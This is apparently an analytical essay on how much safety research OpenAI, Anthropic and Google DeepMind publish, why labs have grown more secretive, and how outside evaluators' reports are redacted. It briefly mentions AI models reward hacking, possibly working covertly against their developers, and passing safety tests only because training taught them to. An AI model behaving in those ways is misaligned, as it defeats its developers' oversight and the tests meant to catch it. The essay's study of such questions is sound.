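The analysis's biggest fault, in its author's view, is that it treats every item alike, although an item means something different at each lab. Google DeepMind's list of papers includes routine research, while a post on OpenAI's or Anthropic's blog is something the company chose to show the public. OpenAI also seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. This makes levels hard to compare between labs. Trends within each lab are more useful, as long as the lab was consistent about what it posted.

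Titles are also limited evidence of what a paper is about. Anthropic's "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" sounds like it is about testing in general, but Strauss and colleagues list it among the important papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model given only the title may well miss this. Such mistakes would distort the trend only if titles became more or less explicit over time. That is possible, since "safety" became a more popular word after 2022.

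The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so the share for a single year has a margin of error of around 40 percentage points either way. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, the margin is about 24 points. The fitted curve uses data from neighbouring years, which makes its general direction more reliable than its value for any one year, but a handful of posts could still change the shape of OpenAI's curve.

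The rising share of safety papers among OpenAI's publications fits the prediction in its Charter. But figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory show that OpenAI's robotics papers almost disappeared between 2020 and 2023, which would raise the safety share even if the number of safety papers stayed the same. The analysis doesn't separate that effect from a real increase in safety work.

For Google DeepMind, three years are too few to compare the periods before and after ChatGPT. The slight rise may also be smaller than the field's over the same years.

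The decline in the safety share of Anthropic's papers could mean that the company is retreating from its policy of not publishing capabilities research. The author suggests a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic may be publishing as many safety papers as before while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, have begun to post more. Anthropic's pattern would then be the reverse of Lab B's.

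The curve groups capabilities research with "something else", so the falling safety share doesn't show that Anthropic published more capabilities research. A study of how AI affects jobs would lower the share just as much as a paper on a new training method. Testing the 2023 policy would require reading the non-safety posts and counting how many would help a competitor build a stronger model. With 86 posts in total, this would take a few days at most.

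### Growth in the field as a whole

The share of a lab's papers that are about safety could rise just because the whole field became more interested in safety. Silva and Oduro measured that interest using 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. A language model picked out possible safety and ethics papers from their titles and abstracts, and a closely related model then checked how central safety or ethics was to each paper.

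*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and gives similar results:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, Silva and Oduro | 34 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| All other papers, Silva and Oduro | 6,912 | 10,576 | 13,933 | 18,878 |
| Safety share, Silva and Oduro | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Safety share, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% |

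The field as a whole followed a trend similar to Lab A's. Safety's share of papers rose between 2020 and 2025 because safety papers increased 38-fold while other papers nearly tripled. The share continued to rise in 2026, when it reached 8.3% at ICLR and ICML.

The close match between the two analyses is limited evidence that they are right, because they probably contain many of the same errors. They share most of their papers, sort them into nearly the same four classes and use language models from the same developer, DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro also ran a model from a different family on a sample. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics, and for 85% on whether the subject was central enough. The second figure is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, but errors of that size could not produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

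Part of the growth in safety papers comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They classed a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability, but a paper on fooling a language model as safety. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, papers on much the same problem therefore moved from reliability to safety. Researchers may also have begun to describe similar work in the language of safety once it became fashionable, and a model given only abstracts can't distinguish that from a change in the research itself.

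The growth is much smaller if safety is defined more widely to include ethics papers, roughly as Strauss and colleagues do. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total throughout. The combined share more than doubled, from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, while the share of safety papers alone grew thirteenfold.

The dispute over whether human feedback research counts as safety work affects the figures for the whole field less than those for the labs. Silva and Oduro classed 398 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 18%, as alignment training. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 761 papers, followed by red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), with 422. Delaney and colleagues classed 39% of the three labs' safety papers as human feedback research. Excluding such work would therefore reduce the labs' safety output, in percentage terms, about twice as much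 as the field's.

### Newer counts for each lab

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* has the most recent figures for individual labs. It searched the full text of the safety papers for organisation names and used a language model to check each match. Between 2019 and 2026, Google DeepMind appeared on 107 safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

These numbers depend heavily on how one credits joint work. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers; its staff co-authored the other 65, which someone else led. Anthropic's number may include papers by people on its fellowship programme, because the authors credited such papers to the host organisation even if only the acknowledgements mentioned that organisation. They estimate that they missed about 10% of the links between organisations and papers.

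Even so, the labs account for only a small part of published safety research. The three counts add up to 232, or 10% of the 2,328 safety papers, and the real share is a little lower if some papers involved more than one lab. The growth since 2019 has come mainly from elsewhere. The share of safety papers linked to a safety organisation or funder on the authors' list fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of the 954 the authors could check in 2026, or 16%.

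Google is more prominent under wider definitions of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford among the world's biggest producers of safety-related articles. A large company that works on many subjects will rank high on any such list, whatever its priorities.

The raw counts are a poor measure of effort for the same reason. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* says that a smaller lab deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research, but that the labs' size was too hard to measure. A plan to have researchers score each paper for quality also failed, mainly because scorers were hard to find. Citations are a rough substitute. Using them, Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more influence on safety research than any of the six universities in their study. A decline in a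 lab's safety papers could therefore matter more than the lab's small share of the total suggests.

The conference figures can't yet show whether safety and capabilities papers followed different trends at any lab. They are eight-year totals, organisations were looked up only for the safety papers, and no number is reported for Meta. But all 55,794 papers have already been classified, and the code is public. Running the same search for company names on the capabilities papers would give yearly figures for both kinds of paper at each lab, at least for Google DeepMind and Meta, which publish enough at these conferences to distinguish a trend from chance.

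## Are the labs' safety findings published as fully as their number suggests?

The labs have published their safety findings less fully than the number of papers suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published plenty of safety research, including findings that reflect badly on their own models, but they have kept important parts of it private. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked a study of weaknesses in ChatGPT, and it published one safety report weeks after releasing the model it covered. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from an outside review of its work. A count of papers would not show these gaps, because it excludes blocked studies and treats a late or heavily cut report the same as a prompt, complete one.

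### Where safety research appears

The labs publish safety research on their own websites, as preprints and at conferences, and some of their researchers post on forums such as LessWrong. No single channel includes all of this work. Delaney and colleagues warn that their list of 80 safety papers leaves out unpublished research and anything the companies shared in other forms.

Companies publish some major documents directly on their own websites, and these can be candid without having gone through a conference. In April 2025 Google DeepMind released *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* as a PDF with a blog post. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, praised the company for its honesty about the challenge of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

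Other safety papers do go through peer review. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts up to 232 safety papers with the three labs' names on them at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026. But there seem to be no published figures for the share of the labs' safety papers that passed peer review, came with code or studied a model that outsiders can use. The list by Delaney and colleagues would be a good place to start compiling them, because it is public and someone could look up all three facts for each paper.

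Access to the model can matter as much as code. Imagine a paper reporting that a new training method makes a model less deceptive:

- If the company has released the weights, other researchers can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further.
- If the model is available only as a paid service, they can question it but can't look inside it.
- If the company has never released the model, they have to rely on the paper.

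A full check would require more than the model's weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what it planned to share with outside assessors, which includes copies of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, and the systems that monitor the models' behaviour. Readers of a safety paper rarely get all of this.

### The studies that Google DeepMind held back

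The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The report drew on seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some of the blocked research compared Google's models with OpenAI's. The scientists said the company had held back work showing weaker results for Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

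The second kind is surprising, because one might expect a company to welcome bad news about a rival. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the reason was that Google DeepMind did not want to appear hostile. The company itself answered, as paraphrased on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that it follows responsible disclosure policies. Under such policies, researchers who find a security flaw tell the company responsible and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish.

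Responsible disclosure is a good reason to delay publication, since publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Most of the danger passes once the flaw is fixed, so it is a poor reason never to publish. Google DeepMind's answer is convincing if it released the ChatGPT study after OpenAI had dealt with the problem, but outsiders would need the study's title to check whether it did.

The practice also depends on the other company having a way to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established vulnerability disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned risks from AI in their policies. A researcher who gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training may therefore be unable to tell whether the company considers that a vulnerability.

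Responsible disclosure can't explain why Google DeepMind would block a paper that found Gemini less capable than GPT-4, because such a result exposes no security flaw. Holding back unfavourable comparisons can also mislead readers of the papers that do appear. Suppose a lab compares the safety of its model with a rival's in 20 studies, and each model does better in 10. If the lab publishes all 10 favourable studies but only 4 of the unfavourable ones, 71% of its published comparisons will favour its own model. The lab will also look open because it has published 14 safety papers.

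### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments on AI safety. The activist group PauseAI (2025) published the letter with comments from the signatories. One of them, Ben Lake, wanted Google to be open about who tests its systems, so the complaint was about what Google disclosed as well as when.

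The delay matters because people were already using the model. If the company describes a risk a month after release, users and outside researchers have a month less to prepare for it.

These delays are also unusually easy for outsiders to measure, because the release dates of the model and the report are both public. Measuring the delay for every major model since 2023 would show much better how promptly labs publish than one well-known case does. The main difficulty would be choosing the start date for models that companies first offer as previews.

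### Few papers on high-stakes uses

A lab can publish many safety papers and still say little about the harm its products do. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers in their study, not only the safety papers, for words connected with eight areas they consider high-stakes. With credit for joint papers divided among the institutions, 67 of the 1,527 company papers matched (4%), compared with 217 of the 3,578 university papers (6%).

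| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
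| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Over a third of the company papers are about accuracy, the area where research most directly improves the product. Excluding accuracy papers, the shares are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or users forming relationships with them, although both were known concerns.

The 4% figure could be wrong in either direction. It is too high as a measure of research on risk, because many of the papers that matched aren't about safety. For example, a paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts would match the word "financial". But the search also missed any relevant paper whose title and abstract contained none of the chosen words, and it left out system cards, in which companies do acknowledge risks such as persuasion. The comparison with universities is more reliable than the percentage,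 because the same search covered both groups.

Universities can't easily fill the gap because only the companies have records of how people use their products, internal reports of safety incidents and the results of private tests. Strauss and colleagues add that partnerships with universities typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. A company's own study of real use may also be incomplete. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for analysing conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using the company's own app but not the businesses that build Claude into their products.

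### Unfavourable findings and good reasons for secrecy

The labs do publish findings that embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues note that in April 2025 Anthropic described how people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, for developing malware and for running networks of fake social media accounts that tried to influence politics. They also credit the company with notable work on sycophancy and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

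Some secrecy also makes people safer. Delaney and colleagues point out that attackers can learn from a paper on defending models against hostile inputs how to defeat the defence, while research on interpretability is relatively harmless to publish. The labs published fewer papers on robustness, which may mean that they did less work on it or that they kept more of it private. They published no papers on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, but for the same reason this doesn't prove that they ignored the subject.

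Labs also withhold safety research for reasons that have less to do with safety. Some methods make a model more useful as well as safer, so publishing them could help a competitor. Sometimes the researchers just don't want to write a paper. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies to a particular omission.

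### What outside evaluators may publish

One possible solution is for independent experts to examine the private evidence and report on it. How much the public learns then depends on what the labs let the experts publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies were also considering having their own staff watch the evaluators at work. A third person said that the information a lab most wants to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over what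 to remove.

The labs' positions seem to have changed quickly. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The claims about the talks come from anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm that they keep some control.

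OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research, which will test whether its models could covertly work against their developers, is more specific. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of the terms:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.
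- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The third condition could matter a lot, because employees may know about problems that nobody has written down. The fourth condition makes the third less restrictive, because readers who saw a public refusal would at least know where to be suspicious.

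METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published enough reviews to show how such terms work in practice. It has been able to criticise the labs. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. But the amount of evidence available to readers has varied widely, as statements in four METR publications show: *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

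| What METR reviewed | Important evidence that the public can't see |
|---|---|
| The risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 | None, except where METR says so |
| Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 | Internal tests, monitoring data and a survey on how the company uses its models |
| Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 | Parts of a private version, although METR describes every important cut |
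| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026 | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The review of the August report shows how much a careful public statement can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's findings from the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

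The public report was correct that the factor, 1.97, was less than 2, but its readers couldn't have known whether it was close to 2 or nearer 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's review but left these details in, which suggests that it could have published them in August.

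For the October assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but cut most of the evidence behind them. It told METR that the cuts were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the cuts. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

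Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If faster AI development is dangerous, as the company believes, publishing methods that speed it up could make everyone less safe. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence would have helped those competitors.

Cotra wants AI companies to publish their evidence about risk as well as their judgements. In a mature field like auditing, investors can accept a verdict without seeing the documents behind it, because they know that auditors follow agreed standards. Cotra argues that AI safety has nothing comparable. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests.

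The October assessment supports her argument. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

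## What caused the changes, and can publication data show it?

Competition between companies is the best-supported explanation for the leading labs' growing secrecy about their strongest models. Senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly given it as a reason, and it fits the kinds of detail the labs stopped publishing. Publication data alone can't show how much competition reduced the number of papers, because several other changes would produce similar figures.

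### Five explanations and what each predicts

A lab may publish less because it wants to keep results from competitors or because it fears people will misuse them. It may have moved researchers to product work, or started putting its research on its website instead of in papers. Its share of the field's papers can also fall just because everyone else is publishing more.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
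|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Papers and details disappear mainly in areas close to products, and mainly after competition increases |
| Fear of misuse | Papers disappear in dangerous areas, such as hacking, even when the work has no commercial value |
| Staff moved to products | Fewer people at the lab write papers, but those still in research publish as much as before |
| Papers replaced by blog posts | Papers fall while research posts on the company's website rise by a similar amount |
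| Growth in the rest of the field | The lab's share of papers falls, but its number of papers doesn't |

Growth in the field is the easiest explanation to check. It probably explains most of the fall in companies' share of papers at the main conferences, even though the number of company papers there seems to have risen. It can't explain why Google appears to have had fewer papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2021, or why companies stopped disclosing the size of their models.

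A switch to blog posts would affect the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic most. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from both companies' websites, so a switch would barely lower the totals in their study, but it would lower a count based on OpenAlex alone. Such a switch also wouldn't explain the missing details about models, since a company can state a model's size in a blog post as easily as in a paper.

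Commercial secrecy and fear of misuse are the hardest causes to tell apart. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models has a commercial reason to keep it private, and may also worry about what careless developers would do with it. Either motive can lead the lab not to publish, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as what the companies said at the time and exactly what they withheld.

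### OpenAI's reasons, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a leading lab holding back work because it feared misuse. When OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, it released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It kept the full model's weights, the training data and the training code private because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam. OpenAI linked the decision to the prediction in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

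OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version that had 117 million parameters. In May 2019, it released a version with 345 million and gave selected partners access to the two largest models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the pauses between releases allowed time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 nine months after announcing it. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, though its partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. Other developers had released larger models by then, so keeping GPT-2 private would have prevented little misuse.

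These events fit the misuse explanation well. OpenAI disclosed the model's size at the start and released the weights once it considered the risk acceptable. A company protecting a commercial lead would have had less reason to do either.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4 as reasons for withholding details of the architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method. The company planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

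Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that OpenAI's secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become important as models grew more capable, according to Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*. He gave a similar answer in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), when an interviewer asked whether safety or money was behind the change. He thought that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason.

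His answers are fairly convincing because safety would have been the more flattering reason to give. They also fit what OpenAI withheld. GPT-4's parameter count would help a rival work out how much computing power a similar model needs, but it wouldn't help a spammer. The safety argument is stronger for withholding the training method, which could also help a reckless or hostile developer.

Sutskever co-wrote the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI treated GPT-2, a far weaker model, as too risky to release all at once. The lack of serious misuse of GPT-2 may explain some of the difference. OpenAI was also making a different kind of decision in 2019, when it had to decide whether to hand over a model, than in 2023, when it had to decide how much to say about one.

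### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind and Meta

At Google, the first public signs of a change came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), Demis Hassabis suggested that labs would have to start thinking about people and countries that read published research without contributing any. The next month, according to The Washington Post, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers that they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. DeepMind was still separate from Dean's division.

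The fullest account of Google DeepMind's rules is the *Financial Times* article of 1 April 2025. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the company placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The embargo applied to work the company considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One current researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

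The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but two people have described the change under their own names. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, a few weeks before the article appeared. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", though to outsiders it might have looked easy. In cases like his, a paper count can miss a restriction, because a determined researcher's total may stay high while less stubborn colleagues give up.

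In January 2026, Hassabis confirmed that, because of commercial pressure, some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable.

If the embargo covers only strategic work, Google DeepMind should have published fewer papers on language models, or published them later, while its biology papers should have changed little. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, expected a wider effect. She told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine the company releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. Counting the company's papers by subject before and after the embargo would show which view is closer to the truth.

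According to The Information, Meta began requiring an additional review of papers from its research lab, FAIR, before publication in autumn 2025. Meta had also pushed FAIR to contribute to products and to spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. The changes upset Yann LeCun, FAIR's co-founder and chief scientist, so much that in September he talked to colleagues about whether he should resign from that role. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports his November announcement that he would leave Meta to start a company, but his earlier complaint doesn't prove that the review caused his departure.

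PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* reports that Meta also announced about 600 job cuts in its AI unit on 22 October that year, including some at FAIR. If FAIR published fewer papers in 2026, a yearly count couldn't show whether the cause was the review, the move towards products or the job cuts.

### Why the order of events matters

A rule can't cause a fall that began before the rule existed. This simple test limits what several well-known events can explain:

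| Event | Date | What it can't have started |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | The fall in companies' share of conference papers, which peaked between 2018 and 2021 |
| GPT-4 report | March 2023 | OpenAI's practice of keeping its strongest models' weights private, which began with GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Google DeepMind's embargo | Reported in April 2025 | The apparent fall in its papers between 2023 and 2024, if the embargo began in 2025 |
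| Meta's additional review | Autumn 2025 | The lack of a technical report for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 |

Google DeepMind's case is uncertain because the embargo may have begun well before the newspaper described it. Carlini's account also suggests that approval was already getting harder to obtain, so stricter vetting could have reduced the number of papers in 2024 even if the embargo came later.

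A written rule may also make official what managers were already doing, and that earlier practice could make papers rarer before the date on the rule. Researchers who expect a restriction might even stop starting new papers. In both cases, anyone testing the explanation would need to know when behaviour inside the company changed.

A drop in publications after a new rule doesn't prove that the rule caused it. At Google, the reported instruction to hold back papers, the push to catch up with ChatGPT and the merger with DeepMind all came within a few months in early 2023. Competition could have led the company both to restrict papers and to move researchers to products, in which case the number of papers would have fallen even if nobody had enforced the rule.

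A rule's effect should also take time to appear. Papers that managers have already approved may keep coming out for months, so comparing the months just before and after a rule could miss its effect.

### Fewer researchers or fewer papers from each?

A company's papers per employee can fall because a smaller proportion of its staff do research, or because each researcher publishes fewer papers. With figures for both, one can calculate how much each contributed. The numbers below are invented.

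| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff in research | 60% | 40% |
| Papers a year per researcher | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Papers a year per product employee | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Papers a year per employee | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Let *s* be the share of staff in research, *r* the papers per researcher and *p* the papers per product employee. Then:

papers per employee = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

The fall from 0.52 to 0.30 is 0.22 papers per employee. To divide it, multiply the change in each part by the average of the others before and after:

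effect of changed jobs = change in *s* × (average *r* − average *p*)

= −0.2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = −0.12

effect of publishing rates = change in *r* × average *s* + change in *p* × (1 − average *s*)

= −0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = −0.10

Changed jobs therefore account for 0.12 of the fall and the lower publishing rate for 0.10. These figures use averages because choosing between the old and new publishing rates would be arbitrary. Changed jobs would account for 0.14 of the fall at the old rates and 0.10 at the new rates.

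The formula is harder to apply to a real lab because companies rarely publish how many researchers they employ. Job titles don't help much. Kahn's article, for example, describes Jakub Pachocki, who helped build GPT-4 and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, only as a member of its technical staff. Strauss and colleagues add that companies have closely integrated their research and product teams, so many people may do both kinds of work.

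A rough answer is still possible for OpenAI. If the 30% drop in its number of papers between 2020 and 2023 was more than chance, a shift toward non-research jobs is very unlikely to explain the whole fall in papers per employee, because the company was growing quickly. If the drop was due to chance, that shift could explain the whole fall, as long as OpenAI had about as many researchers in 2023 as in 2020.

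Neither part of the result directly measures secrecy. Larger project teams can also lower the publishing rate, and changes in jobs may also have a competitive motive. Meta, for example, wanted FAIR to help with products and share less with rivals.

### Following the same people

Another test is to compare what the same researchers publish before and after they change employer. This avoids a problem with comparing companies and universities, which may hire different kinds of people. If an academic who wrote four papers a year writes only one after joining a company, the new job is a more likely explanation than a long-standing reluctance to publish.

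Two large studies have examined AI researchers' moves from universities to companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked publication records to US Census data on employers and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average, while their patents rose by 530%. The patent increase was from a low base, because few academics patent anything, and the chance of patenting rose by only six percentage points.

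The rise in patents means some of the missing work did become public. Outsiders can read a patent, but its owner can stop them from using the invention, so it is a poor substitute for a paper that anyone can build on.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, also found that researchers published less after moving to top technology firms. They estimate the loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science. For comparison, the five main AI conferences published 5,921 papers in 2020, although the estimate isn't limited to those conferences.

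The firms also tend to attract people who have just published. Miserocchi and her co-authors compared researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Simply comparing researchers' output before and after a move can therefore mislead. If people tend to move after an unusually good year, they will often publish less the next year wherever they work, so a fair test would compare them with similar researchers who didn't move.

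The work that movers still publish may also change. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues that covered 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel and less cited their papers became. This could be because companies kept the best results private, or because company work mainly improved existing products.

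This is good evidence that moving to a company usually reduces a researcher's published output, but it doesn't show that the labs became stricter over the decade. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* covers moves to top firms between 2005 and 2020, before the rules of 2023 and 2025. The 65% fall that Akcigit and colleagues report is an average over many years, so it can't show whether the fall was larger for people who moved recently.

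Comparing researchers who joined labs at different times would be a better test of publication rules. Suppose those who joined a lab in 2017 went from four papers a year to three, similar researchers who joined in 2024 went from four to one, and researchers who stayed at universities published at a steady rate throughout. Stricter rules could explain why the later group lost two more papers a year than the earlier one, but so could more product work. Finding out which of the later group had research jobs would help separate the two explanations.

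Researchers' moves between labs would be even more useful, because they would let us compare one company's rules with another's, and there are now more of them to study. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that in one week in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of AlphaFold, to Anthropic.

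People who change labs aren't a random sample, however. Carlini left Google DeepMind partly because of its publication rules, and he acknowledges that Anthropic gave him assurances that other researchers might not get. Because Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, a researcher's paper count could rise or fall after they join, depending on their subject. The gap in OpenAlex's coverage of Anthropic could also make anyone who moved there seem to have stopped publishing.

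### Looking for a longer delay

An embargo should leave a mark that other explanations don't, because papers would appear later after the researchers finished the work. The effect on yearly counts is mostly temporary. Suppose a lab completes 200 papers a year at a steady rate, half of them strategic, and begins to hold the strategic ones for six months from 1 January:

| | Year before | First year | Second year |
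|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic papers published | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Other papers published | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 200 |

The total drops by a quarter in the first year and then recovers, because the lab delays each strategic paper by six months but still publishes it. A lasting fall would need another cause, such as a higher rejection rate or researchers abandoning papers that had gone out of date. If the count ends after the first year, readers can't tell a delay from a permanent reduction.

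Papers seldom give the date the work ended, but there are clues. If a paper posted in October cites nothing published after March, the authors probably finished most of it in the spring. Experiments on a model that the company replaced months earlier also suggest a delay. A patent application by the company for the same method shows that the idea existed by the filing date.

The newest references are the easiest clue to collect in bulk. If, before the embargo, papers were typically published one month after their newest reference, that gap should grow to about seven months for strategic papers afterwards, but change little for the lab's other papers and for university papers on the same subjects. The main weakness is that authors may add recent references while they wait, which would hide some of the delay.

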